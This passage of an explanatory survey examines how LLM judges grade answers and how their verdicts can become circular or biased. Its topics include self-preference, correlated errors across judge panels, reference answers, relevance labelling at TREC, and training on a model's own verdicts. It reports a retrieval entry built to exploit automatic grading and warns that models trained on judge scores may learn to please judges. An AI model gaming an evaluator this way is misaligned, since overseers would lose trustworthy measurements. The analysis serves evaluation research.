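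*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) has a model expand each step of a proof into a full justification, and treats the step as suspect if the model can't. It does this instead of asking the model to find flaws, because the surrounding argument can mislead the model. In the tank problem, the model would have to justify adding the two rates using the description of the pipes, and that would reveal the mistake.

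## How do LLM judges inherit the problem?

A separate judge can still share the weakness of self-checking, even though it has no earlier text of its own to defend. If it lacks the right answer, it may take its premises from the answer it is grading, from its own attempt at the question, or from a reference answer that a model wrote. It may also be the same model as the candidate (the model that wrote the answer), or a closely related model that makes the same mistakes.

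### One verdict, step by step

Suppose an evaluator asks a judge to grade the wrong solution to the tank problem. The prompt contains instructions, the question, the solution, and perhaps a reference answer or a rubric. The judge writes its reasoning and then a verdict. It might write that the inlet supplies 40 litres an hour and the second pipe 30, that 240 divided by 70 is about 3.43, and that the answer is therefore correct.

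If the judge copied the figure of 70 from the solution, its verdict is circular in the same way as Check A. If it worked out the flow itself and misread the drain, its verdict is not circular, but it shows only that two attempts agree. The same is true if the judge compared the answer with a reference answer of 3.43 hours. A reader can't always tell from the judge's reasoning which of these happened.

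Bias is a different fault from circularity. A judge is biased if something other than quality consistently sways its verdicts. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which open models compared pairs of answers in both orders. The judges chose the answer they saw first 78% of the time, and in 55% of pairs they chose a different winner when the order changed. This preference is a bias, but it doesn't make the verdicts circular, because the judges didn't use either answer as support for itself. Conversely, a judge that copied figures from every solution it read might treat all candidates alike, but its verdicts would still be circular.

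### Following the candidate's reasoning

*From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested LLM judges on mathematics problems with known answers. Each judge read a problem and two solutions, including their reasoning, and had to say whether the first, the second, both or neither was right. The best judge overall, Llama 3.1 70B, was correct 90% of the time on GSM8K's school problems, 74% on multiple-choice problems, and 61% on competition problems.

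The four best judges recognised more than 95% of the cases where both solutions were right, and did worst when both were wrong. Judges that followed the solutions would produce this pattern, but so would judges that solved the problems themselves, because the problems both candidates get wrong tend to be hard. Cheng and colleagues found more direct evidence that models adopt what they read. In their study, models became less accurate when shown wrong drafts.

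When exactly one solution was right, the judges did well if it came from the model that was better at the task, but were often correct less than 20% of the time if it came from the weaker model. Stephan and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincingly, and could predict 70 to 75% of the verdicts from simple features of the wording, such as sequences of nouns and verbs. This doesn't prove that the judges ignored the mathematics, because the wording may also indicate which model is stronger, and stronger models are usually right.

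The judges reliably identified the better of two models over many problems, but using them to choose between the models' answers didn't reliably improve accuracy. Having the judge solve the problem too, and then taking a majority vote of the three answers, worked better.

### Where the standard comes from

A judge that solves the problem itself depends on its own reasoning instead of the candidate's. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions on business and finance, with full reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three people marked each answer as correct, incorrect or unsure, and the researchers dropped the 14% of answers that got no clear verdict.

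Five of the models then served as judges. In one test, they had to pick the correct answer from a pair that contained one correct and one incorrect answer. They did this with no reference, with a reference they had written themselves, and with a human-written one. The researchers measured agreement with the human graders by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

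If a judge agrees with people 90% of the time and guessing would give 50%, κ is 0.8. The table separates the questions each judge had answered correctly as a candidate from those it got wrong.

| Judge | Its own answer to the question | No reference | Its own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
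| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Right | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

A judge's own reference answer helped when the judge could answer the question, but usually made its judgments worse when it couldn't. In the tank problem, a judge whose reference answer is 3.43 hours will tend to choose the solution with 3.43 over the one with 24.

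The human reference restored most of the agreement on the questions that the judges got wrong, even though those questions are probably harder and might lead to worse verdicts for other reasons too. The judges therefore mainly lacked the right answer, rather than the ability to compare an answer with it. With a human reference, the small Qwen model could even give better verdicts than GPT-4o without one.

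A reference helps mostly because it is correct, whoever wrote it. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues also gave the judges GPT-4o's answers as references. When the judges graded single answers, agreement averaged 0.61 with these references, 0.69 with human references and 0.46 with none. References that people had deliberately altered to be wrong lowered agreement to 0.21. People can therefore check a model's references instead of writing their own, but skipping the check isn't safe. The researchers reviewed the 40 references GPT-4 had written for the existing benchmark and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

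A judge can also grade its own answer against a reference it wrote, and a mistake that appears in both will pass. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, especially when they used their own reference or none. A human reference narrowed the gap. Earlier, *Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024) found no significant tendency for judges to favour their own answers when given reference answers.

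Reference answers work best when a question has one acceptable answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge graded 500 pairs. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones, was 0.645 without help, 0.852 when the prompt contained relevant knowledge, and 0.919 when it contained the reference answer instead. Part of the reference answer's advantage is mechanical, because a right answer repeats it. On summaries, where many different texts are acceptable, the judge marked more correct sentences as errors when it had a reference, though the increase may be due to chance.

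### Do judges favour their own answers?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, reported that models could recognise their own summaries of news articles and rated them above other summaries. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it favoured them. But an article has no single right summary, so it was hard to tell whether a model's preference was a bias or reflected quality.

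In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks because they could check the answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Judges that were better at solving the problems favoured their own answers more, but mostly because those answers were right. On MATH-500, when exactly one answer was right and the largest Qwen2.5 model chose its own, that choice was correct 97% of the time.

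However, when the same model's answer was wrong and the other was right, it still preferred its own in 86% of cases on MATH-500 and 73% on the factual questions. Chen and colleagues call this harmful self-preference. They found that stronger models made fewer mistakes but generally preferred their own answers more often when they were wrong.

The 86% doesn't show that the judge favoured the answer because it was its own. A model that misreads the drain will prefer "3.43 hours" to "24 hours" whoever wrote it. To separate the two explanations, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They then calculated

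excess self-preference = P(judge votes for its own wrong answer) − P(judge votes for another model's wrong answer)

where both wrong answers compete with the same better one. On the factual questions, the largest Qwen2.5 model gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of winning. It gave other models' wrong answers about 43%, so the excess was 19 points. Llama 3.1 8B started at 35.5%, and its excess was only 0.3 points.

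Across 37,448 comparisons, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference disappeared in this way, and about half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant effect. The results were similar when the researchers used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. When they repeated the news-summary experiment, the effect reversed, with GPT-4 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for those of other models. However, the researchers used GPT-5 to decide which summaries were inferior, so that result depends on another judge.

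Roytburg and colleagues attribute most of the measured effect to uncertainty, since judges vote erratically on questions they can't answer. Their control would also remove the effect of a shared misunderstanding, because a judge that holds a mistaken belief should accept it from any author. In both cases, the judge still approves wrong answers. The cause affects which remedy is likely to work, since hiding the author's name can't help a judge that doesn't know the answer.

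Having judges reason before they vote may help. Chen and colleagues found that this reduced harmful self-preference, and that models trained for long reasoning usually showed the least. But when Roytburg and colleagues applied their control, the benefit was inconsistent, and some Qwen models favoured themselves more after step-by-step reasoning.

### The newest measurements

The models in those studies are now old. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent ones, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. The researchers compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it.

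All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The gap was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places. It gave its own answers an average rank of about 1.7, while the other judges gave them about 4.7. Claude Opus 5 put its own answers first almost every time, but the other judges placed them about second, so its bias was only 0.97 places.

The average slightly overstates how far judges lift their own answers, because a judge that moves its own answer up must move others down. If every judge lifts its own answer by δ places, the other seven fall by δ/7 on average. The measured difference is then δ + δ/7, which equals 1.22 when δ is about 1.07 places.

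Uncertainty might explain part of this result too. A judge that ranked answers at random would place each one in the middle on average, which is too high for weak answers and too low for strong ones. This might account for the two Qwen models, whose answers usually came last and which ranked their own answers 0.3 and 0.7 places higher than the other judges did. It can't explain the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers were already near the middle, or Claude Opus 5, whose answers were the best.

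Some of the preference may still come from shared beliefs. If a model believes a certain drug is the right treatment, it will probably recommend that drug and then approve of the recommendation. Ansari and colleagues held the answer fixed, but they didn't compare it with other answers that made the same medical claims. Doctors also haven't finished reviewing the answers, so we don't yet know whether a judge or the other seven were closer to the truth.

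Hiding authorship made little difference. On 200 of the questions, the bias was 1.24 places when the answers were anonymous and 1.15 when they were labelled by model. Removing the grading criteria didn't help either, as the bias was 1.26 places when the judges ranked a sample of answers on overall quality alone.

### Judges and their relatives

Using a different model from the same developer doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Ansari and colleagues compared model families instead of single models, judges ranked their own family's two answers an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. But that average includes each judge's own answer, so it can't show how much judges favour the other model in their family.

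Awuni and colleagues avoided this problem by never letting a judge grade its own answers. Judges from four open model families compared answers from models in the same four families. The table shows the average share of support for two of these families, counting a tie as half.

| Candidate family | From the judge in its family | From the other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | +0.076 |
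| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | +0.076 |

When the researchers compared different judges' support for the same candidates, all four model families showed a same-family bias, which averaged 6.7 percentage points. Qwen's and Yi's judges were equally biased. A more obvious method would compare how much a judge supports its own family with how much it supports the others, but this doesn't account for answer quality. Qwen's answers were the best in the study and Yi's were the worst. Qwen's judge would therefore look strongly biased, because it gave the other families an average of only 0.460, while Yi's would look neutral, because it gave them 0.501.

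Familiarity may explain part of judges' preference for answers from their own model family. The researchers calculated how predictable the answers were to each judge. On average, a judge gave each token about a 50% probability in text from its own family and 25% in text from the others. Accounting for this reduced the same-family effect by 61%. This result is a correlation, however, and *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes the cause of any remaining self-preference as contested.

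Models can also become related through training. Developers often train a smaller "student" model on text from a larger one, and then use a large model to judge the student. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge favours students trained on its own answers. The researchers gave 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3, and trained separate copies of two small models on each large model's answers. The large models then judged the students' answers against each other.

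Li and colleagues compared each student's win rate when judged by its own teacher with its average win rate across both teachers. The preference leakage score is the percentage by which the first exceeds the second, averaged over the two students. If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other teacher gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

| Judges compared | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
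|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If the effect is the same in both directions, a score of 23.6% means a student wins about 62% of its contests when its teacher judges and 38% when the other teacher does. The bias almost vanished between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, perhaps because their preferences are similar. Leakage was greater when more of the student's training data came from the teacher, and it mainly affected subjective questions.

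This bias doesn't necessarily make any single verdict circular, because the judge can favour a familiar style without using the student's claims as premises. It is hard to notice because most developers don't disclose their training data.

### Three judges with the same blind spot

Evaluators often combine several judges. Suppose three judges grade 1,000 right answers and 1,000 wrong ones. Each accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, and an answer passes only if all three accept it.

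If the three judges' errors are independent, all three accept 729 of 1,000 right answers (0.9³) and 8 of 1,000 wrong ones (0.2³). An answer that all three accept is then 98.9% likely to be right, compared with 81.8% for an answer that a single judge accepts.

Now suppose that 100 of the wrong answers contain a mistake that all three judges miss, such as reading the drain as an inlet. Each judge also independently accepts one in nine of the other 900, so it still accepts 200 wrong answers in total and is as accurate as before. The panel, however, accepts all 100 answers with the shared mistake and about one of the others, for a total of about 101 wrong answers instead of 8. If the same 729 right answers pass, an accepted answer is only 87.8% likely to be right. As with repeated checks by one model, adding more judges that miss the same mistake would never remove the 100.

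Correlated errors harm a majority vote less in this example because it was weaker to begin with. It would accept 104 wrong answers if errors were independent and about 131 if they were correlated.

Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 80% of questions even if they never make the same mistake, so their overall agreement doesn't show how similar their mistakes are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore looks only at questions that both models got wrong, and measures how often they chose the same wrong answer. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. The study found that errors were correlated, and substantially more so between accurate models and between those with the same developer or underlying architecture. Choosing judges from different developers should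 therefore help, but choosing the most accurate ones may partly undo the benefit.

This similarity also affects scores. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) compared judges with many candidate models, including one judge, Gemma 2 27B, that they paired with 38 models on about 8,700 questions each. Their similarity measure adjusts for accuracy and uses the probabilities that models assign to their answers. Awuni and colleagues summarise the result as showing that judges favoured models that functioned similarly to them. A judge may therefore favour a candidate from a different model family.

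*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) measured how often three LLM judges made the same errors as a different kind of automated grader. On 92 health benchmark items that this grader had graded wrongly, the judges gave the same wrong grade 55.8% of the time, compared with an expected 27.5% if their errors had been independent. The three judges' combined verdict never beat the most accurate single judge on any of the study's benchmarks, and on one it trailed by 12.8 points. That comparison favours the single judge, because the researchers used the same data to pick it.

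Panels do better than single judges in some settings. Badshah and Sajjad found that three judges with reference answers agreed with people more closely as a panel than individually, reaching a κ of 0.79. Combining judges can average out their individual errors and differences in strictness. But *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out that combining them can't remove a bias they share.

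The choice of judges can also change who wins. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's make-up altered 18.5% of outcomes, compared with a panel that represented all four model families equally. Ansari and colleagues recommend using judges from several families, but didn't test whether this brings rankings closer to doctors' opinions.

*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, combines several of these precautions. Three judges from different developers grade each essay using a reference solution, and the benchmark takes the median score, so one unusually strict or generous judge has little effect. The judges also grade the reference solution itself, the solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. High marks for the wrong case's solution would show that a judge was rewarding the look of a legal argument. These controls are less likely to expose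 a mistake in the reference solution, because all three judges receive the same one.

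## Can a model's verdicts serve as the standard for testing and training models?

People use a judge model's verdicts in bulk to decide which model is better, which search engine to adopt, or which behaviour to reward in training. The judge's consistent mistakes then become part of the standard, and a system that shares them gets a higher score than it deserves.

### Validating a judge

Suppose a company wants to know whether its judge is reliable. It has a second model grade the same 1,000 answers, finds that the two agree on 950, and reports that the judge is 95% accurate. This has the form of Alston's track-record argument, except that a verdict counts as correct when the second model agrees with it. If the second model is a copy of the judge, the company is in Roxanne's position, because two copies that both read every drain as an inlet would agree just as often. A different model could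 disagree about the drains, but unless that model is reliable too, its agreement doesn't show that the judge is. Checking the second model against a third would raise the same question about the third.

Human labels can end this regress if there is a separate reason to trust the labellers, such as their expertise. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, shows how human and model labels can get mixed. Human experts scored 15 of the 54 code directories in its test suite, and a model calibrated against those scores labelled the other 39. The judge's agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with another model, which the paper calls a real weakness. The judge and the agents also come from the same model family, so they may share mistakes. Rerunning an unchanged set of tests usually changed the result by at most one case, but that shows only that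 the results are repeatable.

Fifteen human-scored items are too few to measure a judge's accuracy well. Even if a judge matched the experts on all 15, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 18%, since a judge that errs that often still has a 5% chance of getting all 15 right.

Human labels can also correct a judge's scores. Let R and W again be the shares of right and wrong answers that pass. If a model's true accuracy is θ, then

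pass rate = θ × R + (1 − θ) × W

which gives

θ = (pass rate − W) / (R − W)

Suppose human labels show that a judge passes 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the judge passes 69% of a model's answers, the model's accuracy is (0.69 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or 60%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing models is more fragile than scoring one, because the judge's error rates may differ between them. Suppose a second model is also 60% accurate but makes subtler mistakes, so the judge passes half of its wrong answers and 77% of its answers overall. If we corrected this pass rate using the error rates measured on the first model, we would get 72% accuracy and conclude that the second model was 12 points better. The human labels therefore need to cover answers from each model.

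According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluators treat the judge's verdicts as ground truth or use rough fixes, such as combining verdicts from several prompts. Neither approach models the judge's errors.

If a judge prefers longer answers, it may be biased towards length, or the longer answers may be better. Without human labels, an evaluator may be unable to tell which is true, because the judge's verdicts could look the same in both cases. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) therefore describes debiasing as an assumption that the evaluator supplies, not a finding from the data. It recommends testing the assumption with a few trusted labels, or presenting the same items in different ways to measure the effect of presentation.

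### A judge against an examining committee

Poland's National Appeal Chamber rules on disputes over public contracts, and lawyers must pass an exam to join it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take the 2025 exam under the same time limits as the human candidates. In the written part, each model drafted a judgment on a case it hadn't seen. The official committee and GPT-4o both marked the drafts. GPT-4o received the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

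| Candidate | Total out of 100, committee | Total out of 100, GPT-4o | Legal provisions out of 30, committee | Legal provisions out of 30, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee marked all three drafts below the pass mark of 50, while GPT-4o marked them far above it. They disagreed most over the use of law. The committee found that the models had misapplied legal provisions and cited some that don't exist, but GPT-4o gave each draft almost full marks.

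Subtracting a fixed number of points from GPT-4o's marks wouldn't correct them, because the gap was 51 points for GPT-4.1 and 77 for Bielik, a small Polish model whose draft the committee considered much worse. GPT-4o also put Claude above GPT-4.1, so favouritism towards its own developer's model can't explain the result.

A correct reference made judges much more reliable in Krumdick and colleagues' study, but GPT-4o had one here and still failed. An examiner can't grade a legal judgment just by matching it to a reference answer, and has to decide whether each provision applies and whether the argument holds. GPT-4o seems to have rewarded drafts for looking like judgments, and their appearance impressed even the committee at first. The experiment used only three drafts and one judge model, which is now old, so it can't show how often judges fail like this.

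### How much human labelling can a judge save?

Even if people have to label some answers, a judge might greatly reduce how many. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that this saving is limited when the judge is no better than the model it grades. Developers often face this situation with a new model, because the available judges are older and may be weaker.

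The same paper shows that uncorrected verdicts can rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets them right plus 10 more. If the judge's answers serve as the answer key, a model loses marks only on questions where it is right and the judge is wrong, so A scores 95 and B scores 90.

The problem also occurs with real models, though they differ less neatly than invented ones. Llama 3 70B gets 79% of the questions right on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. When Dorner and colleagues used its answers as the answer key, the ranking of the ten best models changed drastically.

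High agreement with people doesn't rule this out. If a judge agrees with the true labels on a share r of a model's answers, it can overstate or understate the model's score by as much as 1 − r. Without further assumptions, its ranking of two models is guaranteed to be correct only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 85% agreement, that gap is 30 percentage points, while leading models often differ by only a few.

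Evaluators can correct the judge by combining many verdicts with a few human labels:

estimate = (judge's average score on many answers) + (average of human score minus judge's score on a few answers)

The second term measures the judge's bias and removes it. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method is more precise, provided that scores are yes or no and the answers for people to label come from a random sample. Even with unlimited verdicts, the judge can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

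1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. If the factor is 2, 500 human labels plus the judge are as good as 1,000 human labels alone.

The main theorem assumes that

0.5 ≤ judge's agreement with the true labels ≤ accuracy of the model it grades

It follows that ρ² is at most one half, so the factor is at most 2. Using the judge can therefore reduce the labelling by at most half.

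For example, suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. The judge rejects all 100 wrong answers but also 100 of the right ones, so half of its rejections are false alarms. It agrees with the true labels 90% of the time, which equals the model's accuracy. But ρ² is only 0.44, so the factor is 1.8, and people would still have to label about 556 answers to match the precision of 1,000 labels.

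A judge can agree with people most of the time and still be useless. If the judge in this example rejected one answer in ten at random, it would pass 90% of the answers, which matches the model's true accuracy, and it would agree with the true labels 82% of the time. But ρ would be zero, so its verdicts would save no labelling.

In experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the factor stayed below 2, and was often much lower, except when leading models graded Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor a little, to slightly above 2 when Llama 3.1 405B graded a model about 5% less accurate than itself.

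The ceiling rises if the judge is better at grading than the model is at answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model has a ceiling of 4. A judge could be better than the model on tasks where checking is much easier than solving, or where there is enough data to train a specialised grader. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a corrected judge can give more precise results than human labels alone, especially when the judge is accurate and the model is right about half the time. This is consistent with the theorem, which only limits how much a judge can help.

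### When the grader also ranks

To test a search engine, researchers usually have people label documents as relevant or irrelevant to each query. An engine scores well if it puts the documents labeled relevant near the top. A language model can supply these labels, and it can also rank documents by how relevant it rates them. If the same model does both, its ranking will get a nearly perfect score even where its labels are wrong.

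The case for automatic labels rests largely on a test at the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards institute NIST organises. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) compared human labels with those of UMBRELA, a tool that has GPT-4o grade passages for relevance from 0 to 3. The test covered 77 entries from 19 teams, with recent queries to reduce the chance that GPT-4o had already seen the labels. UMBRELA was more lenient than the human assessors, but its labels produced a similar ranking of the entries. Letting people edit UMBRELA's labels, or label only the passages it hadn't rejected, didn't bring the rankings closer to those from human labels. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that automatic labels can replace manual ones for comparing whole systems.

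Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, dispute this using Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The overall correlation was 0.89, so the rankings disagreed on about 5.5% of pairs. But weak entries are easy to tell apart from strong ones. Among the top 20, the correlation was only 0.51, so the rankings disagreed on about a quarter of pairs. Researchers need reliable comparisons at the top to show that a new method beats the best existing ones.

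Clarke's team had also entered a system designed to exploit automatic grading. It collected the top documents from 15 preliminary rankings, had GPT-4o grade them, and ordered them mainly by those grades. The entry came 5th by UMBRELA's labels and 28th by human labels.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if everyone did this. They reordered every entry by UMBRELA's labels and graded the results with the same labels. Twelve entries scored above 0.95 out of 1 by UMBRELA's labels, but only 0.68 to 0.72 by human labels. Among the top 60 entries, the correlation between the human and automatic rankings fell from 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top five, it was −0.40, which means the two rankings ordered seven of the ten pairs of entries differently.

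The inflated scores are strong evidence of circularity. The falling correlation is weaker evidence, because people had fully labelled only 27 queries, and because reordering every entry by the same labels probably made the entries more alike and so harder to rank consistently. But the simulation supports the defenders in one respect, since the reordering generally improved the entries by human standards too. UMBRELA's labels contain real information about relevance, but they lose their value as a test once the systems use them.

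The problem can arise even when the grader and ranker are different models. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) compared rankings by language models with "oracle" rankings they built from human labels. People and Gemini models both graded the results. The table shows some of the scores on queries from 2019, where 1 is the highest possible score.

| Ranking | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
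|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| RankT5, a model trained to rank | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Oracle | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Oracle, with the best and worst results swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |

The oracle's ranking was far better than those of all seven language models when judged by human labels, but worse than all of them when judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels. Balog and colleagues call this a clear bias towards rankings by language models.

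However, the comparison is also circular on the human side, because the oracle was built from the same human labels used to grade it and so was bound to do well. The experiment shows that language models agree with one another more than with the human assessors. Calling this a bias requires accepting the human labels as the standard. That is reasonable if the engine is for people, though individual assessors can still make mistakes.

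Balog and colleagues found no such bias towards text written by AI. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the documents in 4,000 query-document pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro didn't rate the rewritten versions as more relevant than the originals.

In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) used eight ranking models as judges. In about 40 to 50% of comparisons, these judges matched or beat UMBRELA at reproducing human results, which supports the view that ranking and grading are the same task. Each judge also tended to score its own rankings and those of its model family highest. For example, the judge based on the 7-billion-parameter RankLLaMA put that model first and the 13-billion-parameter version second, while the judge based on the larger model reversed that order. Some self-preference was inevitable because each judge's labels came from the same predictions as its ranking.

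Human labels have gaps as well. In Meng and colleagues' data, people had not labelled 12 to 29% of the passages that one family of reasoning models put in its top ten. This probably lowered those models' scores, since a relevant passage earns no credit if nobody has labelled it.

Defenders of automatic labels have two good replies. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites evidence that language models agree well with trained assessors and generally do better than crowdworkers, so crowdworkers, the realistic alternative, may be worse. Evaluators can also design against circularity. For example, *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a system for grading reports, tied its judgments to source documents and used a different model family from the one under test. It withstood a test designed to expose circular grading.

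But neither reply shows that human labels are unnecessary. Balog and colleagues note that Microsoft has used language models for labelling in its search engine, Bing, since late 2022, but regularly checks their labels against those of trained assessors. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports that agreement between the best automatic labels and human ones was only 0.30 to 0.34.

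In another 2025 track, a model graded the answers but did not supply the standard. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026) reports that the organisers had planned for people to grade the models' answers. Instead, NIST supplied correct answers to 37 of the 50 questions, and GPT-5 compared each model's answers with them. GPT-5 could still make mistakes in the comparison.

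### Does passing through a tool turn a guess into evidence?

Agents can wrongly treat a model's verdict as an observation. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) gives the example of an agent that calls a tool named "risk expert". The tool passes the task to a second language model, which returns "High risk". The software stores this output as a tool result, just as it would store a sensor reading, and the agent treats it as a fact.

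Romanchuk and Bondar call this semantic laundering. It happens when:

1. a statement has weak warrant, meaning little or no support from observations;
2. it passes through a boundary, such as a tool call;
3. the system treats the result as strongly warranted;
4. nothing along the way added an observation or a validated rule of inference.

They then present a "Theorem of Inevitable Self-Licensing", which makes three assumptions about an agent's software. The first is that the software treats statements from the agent and its tools as interchangeable. The second is that it accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it. The third is that it gives each statement a status, such as "assert" or "refuse", and that statements from language models can influence this status.

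In Romanchuk and Bondar's proof, an agent states p₁, and a tool passes it to a second model, which returns p₂. The software accepts p₂ as an observation and uses it to decide the status of p₁. Both statements came from language models, so they conclude that the system is justifying its own claims in a circle. They add that better models can't solve the problem.

Most of this conclusion is already in the assumptions. If the software accepts every tool result as an observation and lets model-generated statements affect the status of other statements, then one model's opinion can count as evidence for another's. Since the assumptions establish only that this influence is possible, they show that the software can't rule out self-licensing, but not that self-licensing will happen.

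The proof also treats two statements of the same kind as if one depended on the other. By the graph definition of circularity, p₂'s support for p₁ is circular only if p₂ rests on p₁. The support is therefore circular if the second model merely accepts and repeats the agent's claim, but not if it works out the risk from the task description, although both models may make the same mistake. If being the same kind of statement were enough to make support circular, one witness's testimony could never support another's.

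Romanchuk and Bondar's solution is to sort tools into three classes:

- observers, such as sensors and database queries, whose results can count as observations
- computations, such as sorting and filtering, whose results can count as observations because they derive from other observations
- generators, such as language models, whose results can't count as observations.

This would stop the software from storing "High risk" as a fact. But a tool's class doesn't show where its results came from. A database might contain a model's earlier guesses, and a query would return them as observations. A simulation might count as a computation even if a model had written its own mistake into it.

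The classes also undervalue a fallible judge. In Romanchuk and Bondar's sample code, anything from a generator has weak warrant, however reliable the generator is. But a judge's approval can be useful evidence if people have measured how often the judge passes right and wrong answers. For example, the strong check raised confidence in an answer from 0.70 to 0.92.

A small change to their definitions could accommodate this. The software could record "the judge approved the answer" as an observation, instead of "the answer is right". The measured pass rates are observations too, and Bayes' rule is a validated way to combine them all, so the judge's approval would count for as much as its record justifies.

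### Training on a model's own verdicts

Training on a judge's verdicts makes the judge's mistakes more serious, because training changes the model to get better verdicts. Balog and colleagues warn that a search engine trained on a language model's labels will learn to return what that model labels relevant, which amplifies any bias in the labels. Clarke and Dietz cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They predict that automatic and human labels will agree less as developers build automatic grading into their systems.

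A model can also learn from its own verdicts. In 2024, Weizhe Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models. A model wrote several responses to each prompt, scored them itself, and learned to prefer the higher-scoring ones. Over three rounds of training, it became better at following instructions and at grading responses. But the main evidence that its responses had improved came from another LLM judge, GPT-4, so part of the gain could have come from learning to write responses that LLM judges score highly.

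For questions with short answers, a majority vote can replace the scores. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Yuxin Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model answers each question many times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the most common one. TTRL greatly improved some models' results in mathematics without giving them the correct answers.

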